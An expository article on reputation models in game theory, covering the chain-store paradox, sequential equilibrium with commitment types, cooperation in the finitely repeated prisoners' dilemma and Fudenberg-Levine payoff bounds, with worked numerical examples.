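# Reputation effects in repeated games with uncertainty about player types

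## What a reputation model contains

A reputation model is a repeated game in which some players are unsure what kind of opponent they face and use that opponent's past conduct to judge. Economists built the first such models in the early 1980s to explain when past conduct makes a threat or a promise believable. This is hard to explain because the threats and promises of interest are costly to keep. A large firm that threatens every newcomer with a price war loses money in each war it fights, though it is well known in business that a firm fights one newcomer to keep others away. A borrower who repays in full also gives up money it could have kept. If only immediate gains and losses mattered, we would expect both to back down.

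### The chain-store game

Much of the later theory builds on an example that Reinhard Selten devised in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) and Trockel retells in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986). A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one possible local competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain store (the incumbent) either accommodates the newcomer or fights it with ruinous prices. Everybody sees each move as soon as it happens.

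Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, wrote the payoffs in a convenient general form:

| What happens in a town | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| The entrant enters, the incumbent accommodates | b | 0 |
| The entrant enters, the incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

A fight lowers each side's payoff by 1 compared with accommodation. Here a is greater than 1, so the incumbent gains more from a town without a competitor than it loses from one fight. The value of b lies between 0 and 1, so an entrant gains by entering only if the incumbent does not fight. (Selten's own numbers, rescaled, are a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.) An entrant who expects a fight with probability f earns b − f on average by entering, so it enters when f is below b and stays out when f is above b.

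Suppose there is only one town. If the entrant enters, the incumbent accommodates, because accommodating yields 0 and fighting yields −1. The entrant foresees this and enters. These strategies, or complete plans of play, form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing its own plan alone. In a second Nash equilibrium, the incumbent plans to fight, and the entrant, expecting a fight, stays out. The plan does not lower the incumbent's payoff, because the entrant never enters. But it is an empty threat, since the incumbent would accommodate if the entrant did enter, and Kreps and Wilson discard this equilibrium for that reason.

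With any finite number of towns, every competitor enters and the incumbent never fights, even though the threat to fight looks more credible when an early fight might deter competitors in many other towns. Selten's argument for this result, known as backward induction, starts from the last town. There, the incumbent has nobody left to deter, so it accommodates and the competitor enters. In the next-to-last town, a fight would lower the incumbent's payoff by 1 without changing what happens in the last, so the incumbent accommodates again and the competitor, anticipating this, enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

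### Why Selten called the result a paradox

The induction contains no logical error. Selten was troubled by a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote his admission that he would fight to deter if he were in the chain store's place. In his experience, mathematically trained people grant that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

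In Selten's original example, the chain store can earn more by fighting early competitors than by always accommodating, provided that fighting deters enough later ones. It earns 5 in a town where nobody competes, 2 where it accommodates and 0 where it fights, so accommodating in all 20 towns earns 40. Trockel imagines a chain store that fights the first seven competitors and thereby keeps out the next nine. Those nine towns alone earn it 45, whatever happens in the last four. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of a course at MIT, asks what entrant 101 of 1,000 should do if the first 100 have all entered and the incumbent has fought every one. Backward induction implies that she should expect accommodation, but it also wrongly predicted accommodation for each of the first 100.

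Selten explained the paradox with a theory of people's limited rationality, while Kreps and Wilson examined what the induction assumes. The induction requires the incumbent's payoffs to be common knowledge, which means that every entrant knows them, knows that the other entrants know them, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that deterrence can return even when every entrant knows the incumbent's payoffs, as long as the entrants are unsure whether the others know. Common knowledge is a very strong assumption in real markets, and a slight doubt is enough to make the argument fail.

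Trockel accepts this as a description of real markets but finds it unsatisfying as an answer to Selten, who had ruled out such doubt. He keeps full information about payoffs and changes the order of moves, so that the incumbent chooses its response before learning whether the competitor has entered. Deterrence then becomes an equilibrium. However, the empty threat also becomes an equilibrium in a single town, where Trockel concedes it is no more plausible than before.

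### Repetition without a last round

The induction starts from a known last town, so another way to avoid its conclusion is to assume that there is no last town. Economists weight an endless stream of payoffs with a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next period relative to this one. A patient player has δ near 1.

An incumbent that fights today loses 1. If the fight keeps out every later competitor, the incumbent gains δa + δ²a + δ³a + … = δa/(1 − δ). This gain covers the loss only when δ is at least 1/(1 + a), or 0.4 in Selten's case. The same threshold appears in Kreps and Wilson's analysis of a game with a known end. When δ is below it, an incumbent with the payoffs in the table gives way at the first entry, however many competitors are still to come.

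Above the threshold, the endless game has an equilibrium in which the incumbent would fight any entry and nobody enters, because a single accommodation would bring in all later competitors. It also still has the equilibrium in which everybody enters and the incumbent always accommodates. This is an instance of the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the theorem for discounted games. If players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the worst the others can force on it and, with more than two players, that a technical condition holds. A patient chain store could therefore average anything between 0 and *a* per town, so repetition alone gives very little basis for predicting the outcome.

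That form of the theorem applies to games in which every player cares about the future. The chain store does, and economists call it a long-run player. Each competitor makes one decision and leaves, so it is a short-run player, and promises about later rounds don't affect its choice. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) illustrates the consequence with the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would gain from joint cooperation. If the two move at the same time, the short-run player cheats in every round, and so the long-run player does too. If the short-run player moves first, the long-run player can punish cheating in the same round, and cooperation can last. A version of the folk theorem still holds with short-run players, but only for outcomes in which each short-run player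 does the best it can in its own round.

A reputation model builds in a link between a player's past and future conduct by making observers unsure what type of player they face. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, distinguishes this from another common use of the word, in which people often say that the incumbent in the no-entry equilibrium "has a reputation" for fighting and would lose it by giving way. In the infinitely repeated game with known payoffs, past and future conduct are linked in some equilibria but not in others, so "reputation" in this second sense only describes the equilibrium the analyst has chosen.

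### Types, priors and updating

A player's type is its private information about itself, which may be its payoffs or a fixed way of playing. The simplest reputation model of the chain store has two types. The normal type has the payoffs in the table and maximises its total payoff over the whole game. The commitment type follows one fixed strategy whatever the payoffs, in this case fighting every entry. Kreps and Wilson instead use a "strong" incumbent with payoffs of its own. It loses 1 by accommodating and nothing by fighting, so in the equilibrium they single out it fights every entry, as a commitment type would.

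Before play begins, the entrants assign a prior probability μ to the incumbent being the commitment type. (Kreps and Wilson write this as δ, which is easily confused with the discount factor.) The entrants revise this probability as they observe play, and the revised probability is the incumbent's reputation. A reputation in this sense is always for a particular behavior. For example, the chain store might have a reputation of 0.25 for always fighting.

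Bayes' rule governs the revision. If the entrants think that the normal type would fight with probability g, then after a fight the reputation becomes

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)g).

If the incumbent's reputation is μ = 0.10 and the normal type fights with probability g = 1/3, the overall chance of a fight is 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40. The competitor enters because this is below b = 0.5. If the incumbent then fights, its reputation rises to 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If it accommodates, its reputation falls to zero, because the commitment type never accommodates.

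How much a fight raises the reputation depends on g as well as μ. If the entrants are certain that the normal type would give way (g = 0), one fight raises the reputation to 1. If they are certain that it would fight (g = 1), they learn nothing from a fight and the reputation stays at 0.10, but they still stay out because they expect either type to fight. Wolitzky points out that consistent play can convince observers that a player will take an action without convincing them that the player is committed to it. Deterrence requires only that they expect the action.

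The normal type may fight competitors to pass for the commitment type. Kreps and Wilson showed that this motive can make fighting early competitors rational even in a game with a known end. Milgrom and Roberts independently showed the same in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982).

### Equilibrium with beliefs, and what commitment is worth

The value of g cannot be chosen freely, because the entrants' expectations about the normal type must match what that type would want to do, given how the entrants respond. Nash equilibrium is too weak a test because it allows empty threats. The usual test is sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson define by three conditions. First, whenever a player has to move, that player has definite beliefs about what has happened so far, including hidden facts such as the incumbent's type. Second, those beliefs agree with the equilibrium strategies,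 following Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Third, from every point in the game, even one that play should never reach, each player's strategy is the best available for the rest of the game given those beliefs.

Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event that everyone gave probability zero. Suppose the entrants expect both types to fight, but the incumbent accommodates. Kreps and Wilson assume the entrants would then conclude that the incumbent is certainly normal. Somewhat less drastic conclusions would also support the equilibrium. But if the entrants' beliefs barely changed, the normal type would prefer to accommodate, and deterrence would fail. A reputation therefore depends partly on an assumption about how observers would interpret a lapse they never expect to see.

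The commitment payoff is the most a player could secure by publicly committing to one action before the other side moves. Economists use it to measure what a reputation could be worth. Each action is valued by what the player earns when the other side chooses its best reply or, if several replies are equally good, the one that hurts the player most. The commitment payoff is the highest of these values. A chain store committed to accommodating would face entry and earn 0, while one committed to fighting would face no entry and earn a. Its commitment payoff is therefore a in every town, compared with 0 under backward induction. Many papers call the commitment payoff the Stackelberg payoff, after the economist who first studied games with a leader and a follower. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, use it as the benchmark for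 a patient player with a reputation to build.

### What to settle about a real case

An analyst who wants to apply such a model to an actual threat or promise first needs to find out which types are possible. The competitors must give some weight, however small, to an incumbent that always fights. Wolitzky notes that a small chance that the incumbent always accommodates changes nothing.

A reputation model also specifies who is watching. A worker who wants to prove herself to a labour market, which pays her each period what it expects her to produce, has a simpler task than one who faces a single boss with his own long-term plans.

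A reputation model also specifies what the observers see. In the chain store game, monitoring is perfect, meaning that they see every past action exactly. Monitoring is imperfect in Mailath's example of a restaurant, where customers taste the meal but never see the effort in the kitchen. High effort makes a good meal more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so a customer who gets a bad meal cannot be sure that the cook was lazy. But even in the chain store game, if nobody enters a town, an incumbent that would have fought looks the same as one that would have given way. Levine and Fudenberg had to modify their main result to allow for strategies that observers cannot tell apart.

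A reputation model specifies whether observers can refuse to interact with the player they are observing. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the incumbent's reputation doesn't change when no one enters a town. That suits a chain store, which wants to be left alone. A restaurant that has lost its customers is worse off, because it can't show them anything until they return.

Finally, a reputation model specifies whether the people behind a name can change. A chain store can change its owners or managers and keep its name. Economists call this a replacement, and outsiders may not notice it. Competitors who suspect a replacement have reason to discount the store's past fights, because the people who chose to fight may have left.

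## How to solve a reputation game with a known end

Solving the chain store game with a fixed number of towns means finding g, the probability that the normal incumbent fights an entry. Kreps and Wilson found g by working back from the last town, as Selten did, while also tracking the incumbent's reputation. They numbered the towns from the end, so entrant 1 decides last and entrant n decides when n towns remain, including its own. The incumbent's reputation when an entrant decides is r, which starts at the prior μ.

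### Working back from the last town

The normal incumbent accommodates in the last town because it has nobody left to deter. Only the commitment type fights there, so entrant 1 expects a fight with probability r. It enters if r is below b, stays out if r is above b, and is indifferent if r equals b.

Now suppose entrant 2 enters. Fighting lowers the normal incumbent's payoff by 1, and the incumbent can recover this loss only if entrant 1 then stays out, which adds a. If the reputation r is already above b, the normal incumbent fights. The commitment type would also fight, so entrant 1 learns nothing, r stays above b, and entrant 1 stays out.

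If r is below b, the normal incumbent must randomise between fighting and accommodating. If it were certain to fight, a fight would leave r unchanged, entrant 1 would enter anyway, and the incumbent would lose 1 for nothing. If it were certain to accommodate, a fight would convince entrant 1 that the incumbent was the commitment type and keep it out, so the normal incumbent would do better to fight. It is willing to randomise only if both actions give it the same expected payoff. Accommodating reveals its type and earns 0 in both towns, so the expected gain from deterring entrant 1 must equal the 1 it loses by fighting. This happens when the fight raises the reputation to exactly b. Entrant 1 is then indifferent between entering and staying out and, in equilibrium, stays out with probability 1/a, which is worth (1/a) × a = 1 to the incumbent.

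Bayes' rule now determines g. The reputation after a fight has to equal b:

r / (r + (1 − r)g) = b, so g = r(1 − b) / ((1 − r)b).

With this g, the overall chance of a fight, r + (1 − r)g, equals r/b. Entrant 2 enters if that chance is below b, which means r is below b². The same argument gives a threshold of b³ for the third town from the end, and so on back to the first town.

1. Entrant n stays out if r is above bⁿ and enters if r is below bⁿ. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.
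2. The commitment type fights every entry.
3. The normal incumbent fights an entry in town n for certain if r is at least bⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise it fights with probability g = r(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − r)bⁿ⁻¹), which is 0 in the last town.
4. If nobody enters, r stays the same. A fight leaves r unchanged if it was already at least bⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise raises it to bⁿ⁻¹. Accommodation reduces r to 0 for the rest of the game.

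### A worked case with 100 towns

Kreps and Wilson illustrate the equilibrium with b = 1/2 and μ = 1/10. With 100 towns, play goes like this:

| Entrant, counted from the end | Threshold bⁿ | Reputation r | Entrant's choice | Normal incumbent's response to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 5 | 1/32 or less | 1/10 | stays out | would fight for certain |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/10 | stays out | would fight with probability 7/9 |
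| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | enters | fights with probability 1/3 |
| 2, after one fight | 1/4 | 1/4 | stays out with probability 1/a | fights with probability 1/3 |
| 1, after two fights | 1/2 | 1/2 | stays out with probability 1/a | accommodates |

Entrant 4 already knows that a normal incumbent might give way, but it stays out because the overall chance of a fight is still 1/10 + 9/10 × 7/9 = 0.8. Entrant 3 enters because its chance of facing a fight is only 0.4. The 97 entrants before it all stay out.

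If the incumbent accommodates entrant 3, its reputation falls to 0 and the last two entrants enter unopposed. If it fights, its reputation rises to 1/4 and entrant 2 is indifferent between entering and staying out. With Selten's a = 1.5, entrant 2 stays out two times in three. When entrant 2 stays out, the incumbent has no chance to improve its reputation, which is still 1/4 when entrant 1 arrives. Since this is below 1/2, entrant 1 enters. If entrant 2 enters and the incumbent fights again, its reputation rises to 1/2 and entrant 1 stays out two times in three.

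The normal incumbent earns 0 on average in the last three towns, so its expected total is 97a, or 145.5 in Selten's case. Its total would be 0 under backward induction and 150 if it earned its commitment payoff in every town.

In this equilibrium nobody fights in the first 97 towns, and the reputation stays at 1/10 throughout. An observer therefore learns nothing about the incumbent's type from a long quiet period.

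Entrants may come in during the end phase, which consists of the towns where bⁿ is above μ. Its length is roughly log μ / log b, which, as Wolitzky points out, doesn't depend on the total number of towns. With b = 1/2, the end phase covers the last 3 towns if μ is 1/10, the last 9 if μ is 1/1,000, and the last 19 if μ is 1/1,000,000. With b = 0.9, entry is more attractive and the phase is much longer, covering the last 21, 65 and 131 towns for the same values of μ. Still, for any μ above zero, the incumbent's average payoff per town approaches a as the number of towns grows, whereas at μ = 0 it is zero for any number of towns.

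The calculation still works after several changes to the game. Kreps and Wilson show that the thresholds stay the same if the incumbent discounts the future, as long as its discount factor is above 1/a (2/3 in Selten's case). Discounting changes only how the entrants randomise. The equilibrium is also the same if a single competitor gets all 100 chances to enter, unless the incumbent is also unsure about the competitor's payoffs.

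### Beliefs after moves that should not occur

An early accommodation has zero probability in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine the incumbent's reputation after one. Deterrence works only if the reputation then falls far enough, which in the worked case means from 1/10 to below 1/16. Entrant 4 would then also enter, and the incumbent would lose at least a, more than the 1 it saved by not fighting. If the reputation fell only to 1/15, the incumbent would lose nothing later, so it would accommodate.

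Bayes' rule also doesn't determine beliefs if an incumbent accommodates entrant 3 and then unexpectedly fights entrant 2. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, entrants ignore the fight. They could raise the incumbent's reputation slightly without upsetting the equilibrium, but if it rose above 1/2, entrant 1 would stay out. Every incumbent that had shown it was weak would then want to fight entrant 2 to regain its reputation.

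Other beliefs can produce quite different play. With two towns, b = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3, there is a sequential equilibrium in which entrant 2 comes in and both types accommodate, because entrant 1 would read a fight as a sign of weakness and lower the reputation to 1/4. This is possible because the strong incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's model has its own payoffs and can choose not to fight if fighting would hurt it later. Kreps and Wilson consider such beliefs unreasonable and rule them out by requiring that an extra fight in the record never lowers the reputation. With that restriction, equilibrium play is unique for priors that don't fall exactly on a threshold.

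The restriction is mild, since it is hard to see why entrants would take a fight as a sign of weakness. It is unnecessary if the commitment type must always fight, because accommodation then proves that the incumbent is normal, and a fight can never make it seem more likely to be normal.

### Many kinds of incumbent and entrant

Milgrom and Roberts take this second approach. In their model, every incumbent that chooses freely loses by fighting, but some lose much less than others. The entrants also believe there is a small probability ε that the incumbent is bound by a rule to fight, and another small probability that it is bound by a rule to accommodate. The entrants differ too, because each has its own alternative use for its money.

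With so much variety, nobody has to randomise. Each town has a cut-off, and the incumbent fights if its cost of fighting is below it. The cut-off is higher when more towns remain, so any incumbent that would fight late in the game would also fight early. When the incumbent fights, the entrants learn that its cost is below the current cut-off. Milgrom and Roberts prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium. An incumbent that accommodates can't be the type that always fights. Every other type loses by fighting, so Selten's backward induction applies from then on, whatever else the entrants believe.

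Early play is also more realistic than in the two-type model. The incumbent might be a type that always accommodates, so an entrant with poor alternatives has reason to test it. If the incumbent fights, entrants can rule out that type, and the incumbent's reputation jumps.

Milgrom and Roberts also calculate how many such tests an incumbent that always fights could face. Suppose an entrant earns 1 if the incumbent accommodates, 0 if it fights, and at least 0.75 by staying out. It enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 0.25. If observers thought a fight was less than 25% likely, then by Bayes' rule seeing one more than quadruples the probability that the incumbent is the rule-bound type. A probability of one in a thousand can quadruple only four times without exceeding 1, so there can be at most 4 entries. For a prior of one in a million the limit is 9, and for one in a billion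 it is 14. The limit doesn't depend on the number of towns, but it does require every entrant to have a decent alternative, since a competitor with nowhere else to go may enter even if it is sure of a fight.

In the model, an incumbent with more towns to protect, or one that gives more weight to the future, will accept greater losses to maintain a reputation that keeps entrants out. Milgrom and Roberts expect this to hold generally, and suggest that people who move around a lot have less reason to build a reputation for honest dealing.

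### Cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma

A reputation for fighting makes a threat credible. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a reputation can also sustain cooperation. Two players, Row and Column, play the prisoners' dilemma for a known number of rounds, choosing at the same time in each round. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns h, which is more than 1, and the other loses l. Backward induction leads to defection in every round, yet people in experiments often cooperate for many rounds.

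Suppose Column believes with probability μ that Row is a tit-for-tat type, which cooperates in the first round and then copies Column's previous move. Otherwise Row is selfish, and everybody knows that Column is selfish. The full equilibrium is very complicated, so Kreps and colleagues instead find bounds on each player's payoff, which are enough to show when a selfish Row cooperates.

Column always has the option of cooperating until Row first defects, then defecting from then on. With n rounds left and a reputation of r, this strategy earns n against the tit-for-tat type and at worst −l against a selfish Row. Its expected payoff is therefore at least rn − l, which is large if many rounds remain, even when r is small.

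A selfish Row can share in this by imitating tit-for-tat. A player who copies the other's last move can't end up more than h + l behind, because the other player can exploit the copier only once before the copier responds. Allowing for the possibility that Column has just defected, Kreps and colleagues conclude that a selfish Row can count on at least r(n − 1) − 3l − h from the last n rounds.

Now let Column have just cooperated, with n rounds left. If Row defects, it gives itself away, because a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated. It earns at most h in this round and nothing afterwards, since both players then defect to the end. If Row cooperates, it loses at most l now and can expect at least r(n − 2) − 3l − h from the remaining n − 1 rounds. Cooperating is better if

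r(n − 2) − 4l − h > h, or n > 2 + (2h + 4l)/r.

Until that point both types of Row act alike, so Column learns nothing about Row's type and r stays at μ. Even if Column is almost sure that Row is pretending, it has no reason to play differently while Row keeps pretending.

The one-time gain from defecting is at most h however long the game is, while the value of being taken for a tit-for-tat player grows with every round that remains. The limit therefore depends on the payoffs and μ but not on the length of the game. Column's own choices add one more round to the limit. In a sequential equilibrium, nobody defects while more than 3 + (2h + 4l)/μ rounds remain, provided that no other sequential equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. A larger limit, also independent of the game's length, applies to all sequential equilibria.

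With h = 1.5 and l = 1, the formula becomes 3 + 7/μ. If μ is 1/10, defection can occur only in the last 73 rounds. A game of 1,000 rounds then has at least 927 rounds of cooperation, and one of 10,000 rounds has at least 9,927. In a game of 50 rounds, the result does not guarantee any cooperation. If μ is 1/100, the limit rises to 703 rounds. It grows in proportion to 1/μ, much faster than the end phase in the chain store game.

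These figures probably overstate the amount of defection. Kreps and colleagues point out that even when Row is certain to be a tit-for-tat player, the formula allows for 10 rounds of defection, though one would expect Column to defect only in the last round.

The result also depends on what each player doubts about the other. Suppose Column suspects that Row prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, while Row is sure that Column prefers cheating. Then both players defect in every round of the only sequential equilibrium. If each suspects the other of preferring mutual cooperation, there are equilibria in which they cooperate until near the end, and others in which they don't.

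### When the incumbent chooses its commitment

All these models assume a commitment type without explaining how a firm becomes one. Milgrom and Roberts mention that an incumbent may have bound itself to fighting in advance. It could, for example, give its managers contracts that reward price wars. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) asked whether a rational incumbent would choose to make such a commitment in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*.

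In their version, the tough incumbent commits to a plan for all the towns before play begins, while the normal incumbent decides town by town. Competitors see every past move exactly, but they see the plan only through a signal that is occasionally wrong, and any plan can produce any signal. The rest is as in Kreps and Wilson, with a prior below b. The only equilibrium outcome, however small the error, is that every competitor enters and nobody fights.

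In equilibrium, the entrants expect a tough incumbent to choose a particular plan. Because an unexpected signal can always be a mistake, they treat any signal of a different plan as an error. A tough incumbent therefore can't change their expectations by changing its plan.

Now suppose the expected plan includes some fighting, and consider the last town where it does. Later competitors will enter regardless, so a normal incumbent accommodates in this town. In earlier towns the normal incumbent copies the tough one, so the competitor here has learned nothing, still thinks a fight unlikely, and enters. The tough incumbent would then lose 1 by fighting without deterring anyone, so it would do better to leave that fight out of its plan. The same argument applies to whichever town has the last planned fight, so the plan can't include any fights.

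This is a serious objection to explaining the commitment type as the product of a secret or poorly visible choice. It doesn't apply to an incumbent whose temperament or gains from fighting predate the game. Adolph and Wolfstetter note that their game reduces to Kreps and Wilson's if the tough type is bound to fight everywhere. They also exclude plans that leave some responses to chance. In a related game with known payoffs, allowing such plans adds an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value, and they accept that the same could happen here.

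### Deterrence when payoffs are known

Milgrom and Roberts use a small example with two entrants and three equally likely situations to show that doubt about what others know can be enough to deter entry. In the first situation, the incumbent fights automatically. In the second, it is normal, but only the first entrant knows this. In the third, it is normal and both entrants know it. The incumbent can't tell the last two situations apart. It loses 0.2 from a fight and gets 1 from a town without a competitor. Each entrant gets 0.8 by staying out, 1 by entering if the incumbent accommodates, and 0 by entering if it fights.

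Suppose the third situation holds, so that everybody knows the incumbent is normal. If the first competitor enters, the incumbent still thinks there is an even chance that the second one is in doubt. After a fight, a competitor in doubt expects 0.5 from entering and 0.8 from staying out, so it stays out. The incumbent therefore expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting and 0 from accommodating, so it would fight. The first competitor foresees this and stays out, even though it knows the incumbent is normal.

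Kreps and colleagues describe similar behaviour in the prisoners' dilemma. Row imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to fool Column. Column isn't fooled but acts as if it were, because this gives it a higher payoff.

The doubt can even be about the length of the game. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge. But the same small doubt allows almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, so, as with the folk theorem, there are too many equilibria to predict what the players will do. The paper also uses Nash equilibrium, a weaker test than the sequential equilibrium of the other models.

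## How to compute what a reputation is worth to a patient player

Solving a reputation game exactly becomes very hard once observers suspect many different commitment types. Levine and Fudenberg instead worked out the least that a patient player can earn in any equilibrium, without working out how the players behave in equilibrium. That minimum depends on the payoffs, the discount factor and the prior probability of a single commitment type.

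### The theorem and its proof

A long-run player meets a new short-run player in each of infinitely many periods, and everyone sees all past actions. The short-run players may consider any number of types possible, but they assign probability μ > 0 to a type that always takes the commitment action, the one that earns the commitment payoff. Payoffs are per-period averages, discounted by a factor δ. By the theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, the normal type earns nearly the commitment payoff or more in every Nash equilibrium.

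The proof considers what the normal type would earn by taking the commitment action in every period. This strategy is always available to the normal type, though it may not be the best one. In equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies, so the normal type's equilibrium payoff is at least what this strategy would earn.

Let r be the player's reputation at the start of a period, and let p be the total probability, across all types, that observers assign to the commitment action. The commitment type always takes this action, so by Bayes' rule the reputation after the action is r/p. Since p is at most 1, the reputation never falls while the player keeps taking the action. When observers doubt that the player will take the action, so that p is below some level q, taking it multiplies the reputation by more than 1/q.

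After n doubtful periods the reputation is at least μ(1/q)ⁿ. It cannot exceed 1, so n is at most log μ / log q. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes the reputation after t periods as μ divided by the product of the observers' forecasts, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ, so that product can never fall below μ.

Next, q has to be high enough that doubts smaller than 1 − q don't matter. The short-run player has a finite number of actions, so there is some q below 1 at which anyone who expects the commitment action with at least that probability replies as if it were certain. In all but the doubtful periods, then, the long-run player earns at least its commitment payoff, u*. Let K be the largest possible number of doubtful periods and m the lowest payoff the player can get while taking the commitment action. The worst case is that all the doubtful periods come first, which gives an average payoff of

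(1 − δᴷ)m + δᴷu*.

K does not depend on δ, so this approaches u* as δ approaches 1.

Only the probability of the one commitment type enters the calculation. Mailath points out that customers may also suspect a firm of working hard only in even-numbered periods, or of working hard until some date and then never again, but the proof still holds. Nor does the proof require a full Nash equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that it is enough for the short-run players to reply optimally to some strategy of the normal type, and for the normal type to reply optimally to them. The short-run players must care only about their own round, because a patient player may have reasons not to give the best immediate reply.

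### The chain store in numbers

In the chain store game with b = 1/2 and a = 2 but no last town, a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2, so every entry that ends in a fight at least doubles the incumbent's reputation. Starting from μ = 0.01, six doublings bring it to 0.64 and a seventh would take it above 1. An incumbent that always fights therefore faces at most 6 entries, however long the game lasts. With μ = 0.0001, the limit is 13. These limits are log μ / log b rounded down, and the same ratio gave the approximate length of the end phase in the game with a known last town.

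The incumbent loses 1 in each town where it fights and earns 2 in each town where nobody enters, so its average payoff is at least 3δᴷ − 1:

| Discount factor | μ = 0.01 (K = 6) | μ = 0.0001 (K = 13) | μ = 0.000001 (K = 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | −0.24 | −0.59 |
| 0.99 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| 0.999 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1.94 |

The negative bounds are uninformative, because an incumbent can always secure 0 by accommodating every entrant. The theorem is therefore of little use at δ = 0.9 unless the prior is fairly high, but at δ = 0.999 even a prior of one in a million guarantees the incumbent nearly the whole commitment payoff.

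Patience matters much more than the prior because K grows only with the logarithm of 1/μ. For a patient incumbent, the shortfall from 2 is roughly 3K(1 − δ). Making the commitment type a hundred times rarer, from 0.01 to 0.0001, about doubles the shortfall. Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.98 has about the same effect, reducing the guarantee from 1.82 to 1.66. An analyst can therefore get a useful bound from a rough estimate of μ, but needs a good estimate of δ. δ depends on how often the player acts as well as on how much it values the future. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.91 for a firm that meets one competitor a year and 0.992 for a firm that meets one a month.

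Still, μ cannot be ignored altogether. For any fixed δ, the guarantee disappears as μ approaches zero.

The guarantee also depends on the entrants' payoffs, which determine q. If b is 0.9, entrants stay out only if they are more than 90% sure of a fight, and a fight may raise the reputation by only a ninth. With μ = 0.01 there can be 43 entries, and at δ = 0.99 the guarantee falls from 1.82 to 0.95.

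### What observers learn, and how the player behaves

The theorem does not prove that observers become convinced of the player's commitment, or that the normal type takes the commitment action in every period. Both gaps are easy to see in the product-choice game, which Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, use as their main example. A firm chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell:

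| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm more in the current period, so in a single round the firm chooses low effort, customers buy the cheap product, and the firm earns 1. Customers prefer the expensive product if they think high effort is more than 50% likely. They would therefore buy it from a firm committed to high effort, and that firm would earn 2, which is its commitment payoff.

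Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort, a 9% chance that it is committed to low effort and a 90% chance that it is normal. Mailath describes an equilibrium for such a case in which a patient normal firm always exerts high effort, because customers would buy the cheap product forever after a single lapse. High effort in the first period rules out the low-effort type and raises the firm's reputation from 1% to 1/91, or about 1.1%. The reputation then stays there, since both remaining types behave the same way. Customers buy the expensive product in every period, even though they are almost 99% sure that the firm is normal.

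In other equilibria the normal firm often shirks. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2020) calculates how often a patient player takes the commitment action when observers see every action and think the player might be one particular commitment type. In games like this one, the frequency (with later periods discounted) can be anything between a minimum F* and 1, depending on the equilibrium.

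In the product-choice game F* is 1/3. Customers will buy the expensive product as long as the firm works hard at least half the time, and a firm that works hard exactly half the time earns 2.5 on average. This is more than the 2 it could secure by always working hard, so it can also have some periods of low effort and cheap products, which earn it 1. If these make up a third of all periods, the firm averages exactly 2 and works hard only a third of the time. It can't work hard less often than this in equilibrium, because its average would fall below 2.

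The general formula for this game is F* = γ(1 − c) / (1 − γc). Here γ is the probability of high effort that customers require before they buy the expensive product, and c is the cost of effort as a share of the firm's gain from selling it. Both are 1/2 in the example. Li and Pei suggest that a tax on the expensive product could make firms work harder in the worst equilibrium, because more demanding customers raise γ and therefore F*.

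A similar formula holds for a version of the chain store game in which the incumbent sets its prices without knowing whether a competitor will enter. With γ and c again at 1/2, the incumbent fights at least a third of the time. A subsidy to entrants that raises γ to 0.9 increases this minimum to 82%. But the incumbent stops fighting altogether if the subsidy makes entry profitable even when a fight is certain.

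A guarantee about a patient player's payoff can be a poor guide to what the player will do next, as Li and Pei show with the example of a government that taxes investors. Suppose an investment costs 0.35 and returns 1, of which a normal tax takes 0.3. A patient government may then expropriate investors in up to 77% of periods, even though it could have built a reputation for normal taxes.

### Noisy signals and random commitments

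Levine and Fudenberg later extended their theorem to imperfect monitoring in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). The extension also covers commitments to act at random, which can be worth more than a commitment to one action. If customers were sure that the firm worked hard 51% of the time, they would still buy the expensive product, and the firm would earn 2.49 instead of 2. Customers see only whether the firm worked hard each time, not the probability that it would, so each action is a noisy signal of the commitment.

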